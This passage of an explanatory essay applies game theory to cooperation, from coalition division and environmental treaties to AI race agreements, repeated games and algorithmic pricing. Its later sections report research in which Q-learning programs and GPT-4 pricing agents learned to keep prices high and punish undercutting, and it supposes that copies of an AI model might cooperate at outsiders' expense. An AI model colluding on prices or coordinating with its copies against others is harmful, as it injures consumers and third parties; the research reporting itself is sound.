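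Fairness and stability can conflict even when the core isn't empty. Suppose instead that A owns the only suitable test facility. A saves 6 with either partner or with both, while B and C save nothing without A. The only division in the core gives A all 6, because if B got anything, A and C could leave B out and share it. The Shapley value gives A 4 and the others 1 each. A and B would then have 5 between them, but they could save 6 without C.

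The conflict disappears in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In these games the Shapley value is always in the core, as *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) notes. For the original three developers to meet this condition, the third would have to add at least 6, as much as the second adds, for a total of at least 12.

The Shapley value can also measure power when coalitions form by voting. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament of 100 seats has two parties with 46 seats each, one with 5 and three with 1 each. The party with 5 seats has the same Shapley value as each of the large ones, a third, because any two of these three make a majority. The single-seat parties have a value of zero. An international body that gave its members votes in proportion to their computing power could distribute actual influence just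 as unevenly.

### The rules of negotiation matter too

Even with perfect enforcement, how the parties negotiate can determine whether they all cooperate. In a model that Okada reviews, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of its gains. If everyone invited accepts, the coalition forms and its members leave the negotiation. If anyone refuses, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the delay reduces everyone's gains.

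Suppose three developers who save 6 in a pair and 8 together negotiate this way, and each round of delay loses 5% of the gains. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, a developer accepts any offer of at least 2. The proposer can give one partner 2 out of 6 or two partners 2 each out of 8, and keeps 4 in both cases. The equilibrium holds only if proposers leave someone out about 84% of the time. If they did so less often, developers could expect more from refusing and would hold out for more than 2. The share rises towards 100% as the loss from delay shrinks, so patience makes full cooperation less likely here. If a round of delay loses more than a quarter of the gains, the proposer always invites both. Okada shows more generally that very patient players form the full coalition with equal shares only if no smaller coalition is worth more per member. The example fails this condition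 because a pair is worth 3 per member and the full group 2.67.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed different rules, which Serrano describes. A proposal passes only if everyone still in the negotiation accepts it, so a pair can't leave with a deal of its own. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer has to leave with nothing. Under these rules, players whose strategies don't depend on past rounds can expect to get their Shapley values. The three developers would all join and save 8. Under the first set of rules they usually save only 6, even though the courts are equally good in both cases.

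### Treaties that nobody enforces

No court can make states join a treaty or make companies in different countries join an agreement. Economists who study environmental agreements therefore use non-cooperative game theory to ask how large a voluntary treaty can be.

Take *n* parties that each put some effort into a common good, such as cleaner air or published safety research. Everyone benefits equally from everyone's effort, and effort gets more expensive the more of it a party makes. If party *i* makes effort *eᵢ*, its payoff is

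(*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*) − *eᵢ*²/2.

A party gains 1 and loses *eᵢ* from one more unit of effort, so a party that considers only itself stops at an effort of 1. Ten such parties get 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 each. If all ten join a treaty and maximise their combined payoff, each unit of effort is worth 10 to the group, so each party makes an effort of 10 and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

If only *k* parties join, each member makes an effort of *k* and each outsider an effort of 1. A member then gets *k*²/2 + *n* − *k*, and an outsider gets *k*² + *n* − *k* − ½. The table gives some results for ten parties. Its last column assumes that the other members stay and adjust their effort to the smaller treaty.

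| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised the usual test of stability in 1983, for price cartels. A cartel or treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In this model, a member who leaves a treaty of *k* members gains (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. This is zero for three members and positive for more, so the largest stable treaty has three members. They get 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 15.5 each.

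The number of parties, *n*, doesn't appear in that formula, so the limit is three members whether there are ten parties or a hundred. A treaty of three achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation when there are ten parties, and about 0.1% when there are a hundred. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994 reached similar results, typically two or three members (recounted in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). In his 1994 paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett also tried a second model, with repeated play, and concluded from both models that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

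Countries had negotiated more than 140 environmental treaties by 1991, according to the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture. This is compatible with Barrett's conclusion if many treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway.

The term "self-enforcing" is too strong here, because the model lets parties choose freely whether to join but assumes that members then make the effort they agreed to. A member of the three-party treaty who secretly cut its effort from 3 to 1 would get 13.5 instead of 11.5. Even if an outside power prevented such cheating, only three of the ten parties would sign. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must therefore enforce participation as well as compliance.

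Measures that improve compliance can reduce participation. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that larger fines deter cheating but may discourage parties from joining, whereas better detection deters cheating without this drawback. In the three-party treaty, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so even a small risk of a mistaken fine would make it leave.

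### What a party expects to happen if it leaves

In the treaty model, a party acting alone gets 9.5 if nobody cooperates and 81.5 if the other nine do. A characteristic function gives each coalition only one value, so it cannot represent both outcomes. Theorists therefore sometimes use a partition function, which lets a coalition's value depend on how everyone else is grouped.

Whether a party leaves an agreement depends on what it expects the others to do next. D'Aspremont's test assumes that the others stay together. In their work on cooperative games, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that the whole agreement collapses if anyone leaves. A party that left the ten-party treaty would then see its payoff drop from 50 to 9.5, so all ten would stay. Grabisch and colleagues explain that the same kind of payoffs can lead to small treaties or a universal one, depending on what is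 assumed to happen after a party leaves.

Neither assumption is very realistic. After one departure, the remaining nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up, so they seem unlikely to give up. But they might not all stay either. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis studied farsighted parties, who work out where a chain of departures would end. In the ten-party example, a treaty of eight such parties is stable if a party stays when it is indifferent. If one of the eight left, two more would follow, and the treaty would settle at five members. The first to leave would then get 29.5, less than the 34 it had as a member.

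Foresight raises the largest stable treaty from three members to eight, without any penalty. But it requires each party to predict the others' reactions correctly and to trust them to do the same. The two outsiders also get 65.5 each, nearly twice as much as a member, so the parties would have good reason to dispute who stays out.

### Ways to make a treaty larger

A penalty on outsiders, such as a restriction on trade, makes leaving less attractive. To attract a fourth member, the penalty must exceed 1.5, the difference between 15.5 and 14. To keep all ten in, it must be at least 31.5. A penalty large enough to attract a fourth member may therefore be far too small to keep all ten in, unless it becomes more severe as the treaty grows. Trade restrictions might do this automatically, since being cut off from nine trading partners hurts more than being cut off from three. Benefits that only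 members can have, such as access to shared research, work in the same way. Grabisch and colleagues found that a cost of leaving can make the stable coalition larger. But trade restrictions also hurt those who impose them, and Barrett warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Side payments between identical members work only if some of them have already committed themselves to stay. Without that commitment, four members will stay only if each ends up with at least the 15.5 it could get outside, which takes 62 in total, and the four have only 56. The original three could pay another party 1.5 to join and still gain, but each of them would then do better to leave. The remaining outsiders would gain even more from a fourth member, 6 each, but each would prefer that another outsider paid.

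*Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty theory to space debris, cites research in which differences in costs and benefits between parties allow larger agreements. But a large membership can still be disappointing. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model in which large treaties are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

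The treaty could also have a minimum participation rule, under which it takes effect only once enough parties have ratified it. If the minimum is all ten, a party that refuses gets 9.5 instead of the 81.5 it would get without the rule. Signing is safer than hunting stag, because a party that signs when the others don't loses nothing. But once a party has refused, the other nine would like to drop the rule and get 41.5 each, and a party that expects them to do so will refuse. The rule therefore works only if the parties can't easily change it. Shepsle found the same problem in the United States Senate.

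### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known counterexample to the pessimistic result is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett (1999) counts protecting the ozone layer among the problems whose basic form resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Yet every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009, and its parties have phased out nearly all of the substances it bans.

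The protocol used all three of these devices. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990, richer members agreed to pay for a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. A country that stayed out would have lost suppliers, customers and possibly financial help. The small-treaty result assumes that none of these devices is available, so the protocol's success doesn't contradict it, but does suggest that the devices can work outside the models.

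It is harder to tell how much they contributed, because the payoffs were favourable too. American estimates at the time put the benefits of cutting the chemicals, mostly from avoided skin cancers, far above the costs even if the United States acted alone. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Climate change has offered these advantages to a lesser degree. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases without comparable trade measures. But the two problems differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the treaties' design.

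### Coalitions to limit AI

Frontier AI involves few states, which favours agreement because universal membership in the treaty model is stable with only two or three parties. Relative size also matters. In a similar model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. Two countries with equal populations can therefore keep a treaty, but a smaller third country will prefer to stay out and benefit from their effort.

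Recent proposals try to deal with roughly this situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that would far surpass human abilities, describes its parties as a coalition that is viable only if both the United States and China belong. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes starting with a smaller group, which would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. Penalties could escalate to full economic isolation. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, Snower and Twomey (2026) also recommend coalitions backed by trade measures, as a second-best solution where global coordination is infeasible.

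The pollution model probably understates the penalty such a coalition would need. In that model, an outsider only benefits from the members' effort, but a state outside an AI agreement might also overtake the members while they hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares possible agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement is more stable the smaller this improvement is and the more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentives also depend on how far ahead the leading state is when it signs.

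*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this lead explicitly. Two states each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, which in the model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think the harm from a catastrophe is large enough compared with the benefit of winning, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think the harm is small enough, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to, and cases where the leader pauses while the state behind races to catch up. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable.

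In this model, a joint pause requires no penalty or outside enforcer, only fear of the outcome and, in the intermediate cases, trust. But the result depends on the states' own estimates of the danger. Roussel and colleagues point to surveys and open letters as signs that concern is rising, but these are weaker evidence about what governments would do. The model also gives each state only two options, so it leaves out the partial or hidden violations that a real agreement would have to detect.

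### Coalitions of AI agents

Researchers have also begun to apply coalition theory to LLM agents. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents that each maximise their own reward receive compensation based on the Shapley value. This value is easy to calculate for two agents, because it is the average of what an agent earns alone and what it adds by joining the other, but calculating it exactly for ten agents requires valuing 1,023 coalitions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, point out that such methods divide the credit within a fixed team and don't determine which teams would form.

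Guo and colleagues studied that question in 2,400 trials with the older models GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3. Each agent had a set of skills and stated which groups it preferred to work in. The researchers called a grouping stable if no single agent preferred to move. With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the groupings were stable. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that guided them through comparing groups raised it to 73.2%. Much of the instability arose because the agents often gave different answers when two groups were close in value.

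A stable grouping needn't involve any cooperation, however. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two agents working together are worth 0.21 in total, and adding a third reduces this to 0.07 because of the extra coordination required. By the same formula, each of the three is worth at least 0.30 alone, so the stable outcome is for all three to work alone. The trials also tested only whether a single agent wanted to move, whereas the core requires that no group of agents wants to leave together. Because the agents stated preferences instead of making promises, the results don't show whether an agent would do its share of the work after joining.

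## Repeated dealings and choice of partner

Whether an agent does its share of the work after joining a group may depend on whether it will meet the same partners again. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector can take its 3 points and leave. When players expect further rounds, each can base its later moves on what the other did earlier, and the prospect of retaliation can keep both cooperating. This is called direct reciprocity, and it is the main way selfish rivals can come to cooperate without a court or other enforcer.

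### How much the future has to count

After each round, the same two players meet for another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. A game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or four rounds if δ is 0.75. Suppose both developers in the running example follow a plan called Grim, in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

A developer that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, so it expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

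2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

When δ is 0.75, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting is worth 6, but when δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting about 3.3. The threat of punishment is credible, and nobody has to be paid to carry it out. Once cooperation has broken down, each developer expects the other to defect, so its own best move is to defect too.

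In theory, the players must also be unsure when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Why slow detection is the weak point

So far, each developer has seen the other's defection before the next round. Suppose instead that cheating comes to light only after *k* rounds. Compared with a developer that cooperates, a cheat gains 1 per round until then and loses 1 per round afterwards. Cheating doesn't pay if the game has at least an even chance of outlasting the delay:

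δᵏ ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ (1/2)^(1/*k*).

| Rounds before cheating comes to light | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of the game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6.3 rounds |
| 12 | 0.94 | 17.8 rounds |

A harsher threat can't make up for the delay, because permanent defection is already the worst that either player can do to the other in this game. The players have to detect cheating sooner, make the relationship last longer, or reduce the gain from cheating. If each round lasts a month and δ is 0.9, for example, the players can sustain cooperation with a delay of six months but not seven. A developer that had promised to slow down might well be able to hide a training run for that long.

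Some cheating may go unnoticed. If the other side notices each defection with probability *q*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*), so δ must be at least 0.8 when it notices one in four. In the running example, though, a victim would always notice, because its own payoff drops from 2 to 0. Cheating can stay hidden only if the harm appears late or could have another cause, as may be true of a rival's lead in AI research.

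### Repetition permits cooperation but doesn't select it

James Friedman in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986, proved versions of what economists call the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. The threats that sustain these payoffs are credible because players would do best to carry them out.

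In the running example, a player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, but it also covers unfair arrangements. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every third one, and both switch to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. A averages 2.33 per round and B 1.33, but a patient B will accept this because permanent defection would give it only 1.

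Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is. The table shows A's and B's expected total payoffs when δ is 0.75 and each chooses between Grim and always defecting.

| | B plays Grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Grim** | 8, 8 | 3, 6 |
| **A always defects** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Grim is A's better choice if A thinks the chance that B plays Grim is at least (1 − δ)/δ. The threshold is one third in this table and one ninth when δ is 0.9, but when δ is 1/2, A has to be certain that B will play Grim. Promises don't help much, because a player who plans to defect also gains by making them, as in the second version of the stag hunt.

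### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the rules. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, 200 against a copy of itself and 200 against a program that moved at random. In each round, both programs scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The program with the highest total won.

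Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won Axelrod's first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. It can never outscore its partner, but it averaged 504 points per game, not far below the 600 that two constant cooperators would each get. Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs, whose entrants knew the results of the first but not how long the games would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod put its success down to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

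Later work supports the advice to be nice better than it supports tit for tat itself. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened if the 15 programs, including the random one, had played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time and the most successful program 30%, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%.

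For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate related strategy won most of the rest. They also added newer strategies and found that the original set of entries had been especially favourable to tit for tat. Tit for tat never came first in a tournament of 176 strategies that was repeated 50,000 times for *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

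Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two such players are cooperating and A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A goes back to cooperating, and in the round after, A copies B's defection while B cooperates. They take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, and each averages 1.5 per round in the running example instead of 2. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) names several strategies that do better in tournaments with such mistakes. One of them, Generous Tit For Tat, sometimes cooperates even after the other player defects.

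### What people do in the laboratory

A tournament shows which programs score well against a particular set of opponents, but people may not play the way those programs do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made about 157,000 choices. Each person played a series of games, usually with a new partner each time, and in most of the experiments a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued.

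Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with fairly mild payoffs. On the scale of the running example, a lone defector would get 2.5 instead of 3, and its victim 0.5 instead of 0.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

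Beginners hardly respond to δ, but experienced players respond strongly. This may be why early experiments, in which people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, found so little effect.

The theoretical threshold matters too. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, the share of people who opened by cooperating fell from 34% in their first game to 14% in their seventh. Where it could be, the share barely changed, from 51% to 49%. But with δ at 0.9, where cooperation could be an equilibrium under all three sets of payoffs in the data, the share who opened their seventh game by cooperating ranged from 30% to 87%, depending on the payoffs. People cooperated less when defecting was more tempting, and also when cooperating with a defector was more costly. That second factor isn't in the formula for the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it matters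 to anyone unsure what the other player will do.

Cooperation was more common where Grim was the better plan even against a partner equally likely to play Grim or always defect. In the running example, this requires δ to be at least 2/3. By the fifteenth game, 63% of people opened by cooperating where this stricter condition held, compared with 20% where it didn't. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though their new partner was usually someone else.

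People seem to cooperate in these games mainly because it pays. The strategies of always defecting, Grim and tit for tat accounted for most of the play. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, intelligence, gender or attitude to risk affected cooperation. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, players could choose differently depending on whether the round was the last, and they defected more often when it was. Selfish AI agents might therefore cooperate for the same reasons, but that needs separate experiments.

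These results count against the claim that cooperation always needs institutions, since defectors were punished only by their partners. But the experimenters helped by keeping each pair together and usually reporting every move accurately. When Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse one choice in eight, people could still sustain cooperation, but they used more lenient and forgiving strategies. Those players still received their noisy report straight after each round, so the experiment provides little evidence about cheating that stays hidden for months.

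### Competing to be chosen as a partner

In a group, it is hard to punish one free rider alone, because someone who stops contributing also hurts everybody who cooperated. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of large populations, emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on who deals with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Being able to leave a partner lets people punish only those who defect, and also makes them compete for good partners.

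Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested this on networks of people in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) reused the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* and describe the design in detail. Groups of about 20 people played online, starting with a fifth of all possible links between them in place. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or paid nothing and gave nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't withhold help from defectors alone.

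In some groups, the links never changed, and in others the software reshuffled them at random. In the rest, the software picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That member could then break the link between them or, if there was none, create one. Cooperation stayed high when players could revise 30% of pairs but declined over time in all the other groups. Players tended to drop defectors and link up with cooperators.

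The payoffs help to explain why. A link between two cooperators earns each of them 50 points a round, while a cooperator linked to a defector loses 50. Cutting that link punishes the defector and saves the cooperator 50 points a round, so no one has to give up points to punish.

But the threat of being dropped was probably not enough on its own. With 30% of pairs up for revision, each neighbour can cut a given link in 15% of rounds. If the neighbour keeps cooperating until then, a defector can expect about 312 points from the link, compared with 250 for a cooperator. Some of the incentive must have come from elsewhere, such as the new partners that cooperators attracted or the risk that neighbours would stop cooperating.

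Competition for partners can thus sustain cooperation without a central punisher. But in this experiment the software gave participants free and truthful information about what a possible partner had just done. Without that information, the ability to change partners could help cheats, because they could move on to a new victim before the last one retaliated. Cooperation would then depend heavily on how strangers learn each other's reputations.

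Choice of partner also requires alternatives. A business could stop using an AI agent that cheated it and switch to another, if others were available. A frontier developer can refuse to share research with a rival, but it can't choose who its rivals are, and that rival may keep racing either way.

### Competition between groups

Competition between groups can also produce cooperation. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, gave each person in a Paris experiment 10 euros per round and paired them with a stranger. Each could put money into a common pool, which grew by half and was split equally between the two. A euro in the pool returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing. People changed partners after each of the 19 rounds, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

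About half of the participants played under an extra rule. A pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another pair, drawn at random. If everyone gives all 10 euros, each ends up with 15. Someone who gives 9 instead makes the pair lose and ends up with only the 1 euro they kept. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium, as is any other amount that everybody gives. Like repetition, the rule permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, because giving nothing is also an equilibrium. If nobody gives, each person keeps 10 euros, while a lone contributor of 1 euro would end up with 9.75.

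In the ordinary game, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell well below 1. With competition between pairs, it started just under 5, rose above 6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of those who had competed said people can generally be trusted, compared with 51% of the others.

Francois and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After American states opened their markets to banks from other states, which led to more new firms and more competition, the share of residents who said people can be trusted rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year. In Germany, people who moved to more competitive industries tended to become more trusting. According to Francois, quoted in *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), employers who can't get their staff to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can. But answers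 to a survey question about trust are only indirect evidence of cooperation, and changing jobs can affect people in many other ways.

The effect of competition depends on who competes with whom. In Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, acquaintances played an investment game and were less trustworthy when they competed with members of their own group than when they competed with another group or not at all. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* likewise stresses that the effect depends on the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

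Rivalry between groups encourages cooperation within each group but not between them. If two AI companies race, each company's employees may work together better, and the race may go faster. If two countries race, companies within each country might share research they would otherwise keep from each other. Neither kind of cooperation helps with a joint slowdown, which requires the rival groups to cooperate with each other.

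### Copied agents and races that one side can win

Direct reciprocity works best when the players have a long horizon, keep the same partner, can see each other's actions and have comparable power. AI agents may not meet the first two conditions. An agent that exists for a single task has no later rounds to lose. Its operator may have some, but only if the other side can connect the agent with the operator. If the operator can replace a cheating agent with a new one under another name, the victims don't know whom to punish. If they can trace half of all cheating, δ must be at least 2/3 by the formula for undetected defections. If they can trace none of it, no δ below 1 is enough.

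Copies of the same agent may cooperate with each other at the expense of everyone else. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* recounts that in 2004, a strategy based on teams instead of reciprocity won an anniversary tournament with 233 entries. Programs on the winning team recognised each other by their opening moves, and some then sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's. Copies of one AI model might do something similar. Reciprocity can harm outsiders even when the agents are not copies, as when sellers, or their pricing software, keep prices high because each would answer a price cut with another.

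An agent's actions may be easier to observe than a developer's, since software can log every message and payment. But a log is useful only to those who can read it, and they can't necessarily use it to predict what the agent will do next.

For a race between developers, comparable power is the more doubtful condition. Retaliation deters defection only if it hurts, and it may hardly hurt a developer that is far ahead. If a strong developer gets 1.8 per round from mutual defection instead of 1, δ must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.8), or about 0.83, for it to cooperate. If it gets more than 2, it prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the threat of retaliation will not make it cooperate.

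The problem is worse if a defector can win outright. Suppose a surprise defection has a chance *w* of ending the race at once, after which the winner gets 3 in every later round. If it fails, both sides defect forever. Cooperation then requires

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *w*)).

With a one-in-four chance of winning, δ must be at least 2/3 for cooperation to last. With a chance of one half or more, even the most patient players will defect, because a longer future increases both the value of victory and the harm from retaliation.

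That chance might be small early in a race and grow as the finish approaches. If both sides can foresee a date after which defecting will be to their advantage, cooperation unravels backwards from that date, just as it does from a known last round. People don't reason quite so far ahead, and in experiments with a known last round they often cooperate at first and stop only towards the end. Two developers might likewise keep an agreement for years and then break it when the technology was nearly complete, which may be when caution matters most.

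## Cooperation that nobody arranged: pricing algorithms and groups of agents

Two petrol stations on the same road can expect to compete on price for years. Each can see the other's prices, and neither can win outright by undercutting the other once. These conditions favour cooperation that enforces itself. In markets like this, pricing software has kept prices high without a contract, an enforcer or an instruction to cooperate. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that cooperation needs institutions. Because customers pay the higher prices, the practical concern is usually how to stop this cooperation.

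### Programs that learned not to undercut

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each let a learning program set their prices. Suppose there are 100 potential customers and each unit costs 1 to make. Under the paper's demand formula, competing firms charge about 1.47 and earn 22 each per round. If both charge 1.92, as a monopolist who owned both would, each earns 34. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns 41 and the other earns 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with prices as the moves. If both firms play Grim, high prices can last when δ is at least 0.39, and Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95.

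The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the last round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices, *s*, and each price *p* it could charge next, a program kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of the profit to expect from then on. After each round, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had just charged:

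new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × (profit this round + δ × highest *Q* in the new situation),

where α is the speed of learning. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, often at first and then less and less. The programs started with no knowledge of demand and could communicate only through their prices.

By the time the programs settled down, profits had typically risen 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. At 85%, each firm in the example would earn about 32. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both returned to roughly their previous prices over the following rounds. This punishment was far milder than Grim's, but it was usually enough to make the price cut unprofitable. The gain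 was smaller with more firms, at 64% of the possible maximum with three and 56% with four.

### Language models set prices too

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation, or the fact that the rival was a computer.

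Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both versions. They rose further under the version that stressed profitability, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Some runs ended with prices above the monopoly level, which suggests that the agents had not worked out the best price for a cartel.

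The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. But agents rarely mentioned price wars unprompted, so other considerations probably mattered too. On average, the agents also responded to a low price with low prices of their own, and this response faded over several rounds, much as it had with Q-learning.

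### Evidence from German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted. A 2020 version of the study estimated that rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after adoption.

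If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened. Still, the evidence that stations adopted the software is indirect, and nobody outside the companies could inspect it to see whether it punished price cuts.

The stations also had some help from an institution. Since 2013, German law has required them to report price changes promptly to a public authority, which passes the data to consumer apps. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a station learn almost at once that a rival has cut its price. Calvano and colleagues' programs and the GPT-4 agents had the same advantage, because the simulation showed every price to both sides. So these cases show that rivals can cooperate without an enforcer, but not that they can do so without monitoring.

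### Objections to the simulations

Q-learning is very slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds to learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices in the German petrol market changed about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take about 114 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market. Other kinds of program can be faster, however. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested more advanced algorithms, which in some runs learned to collude much faster. Language models come already trained, so GPT-4 needed no more than 300 rounds.

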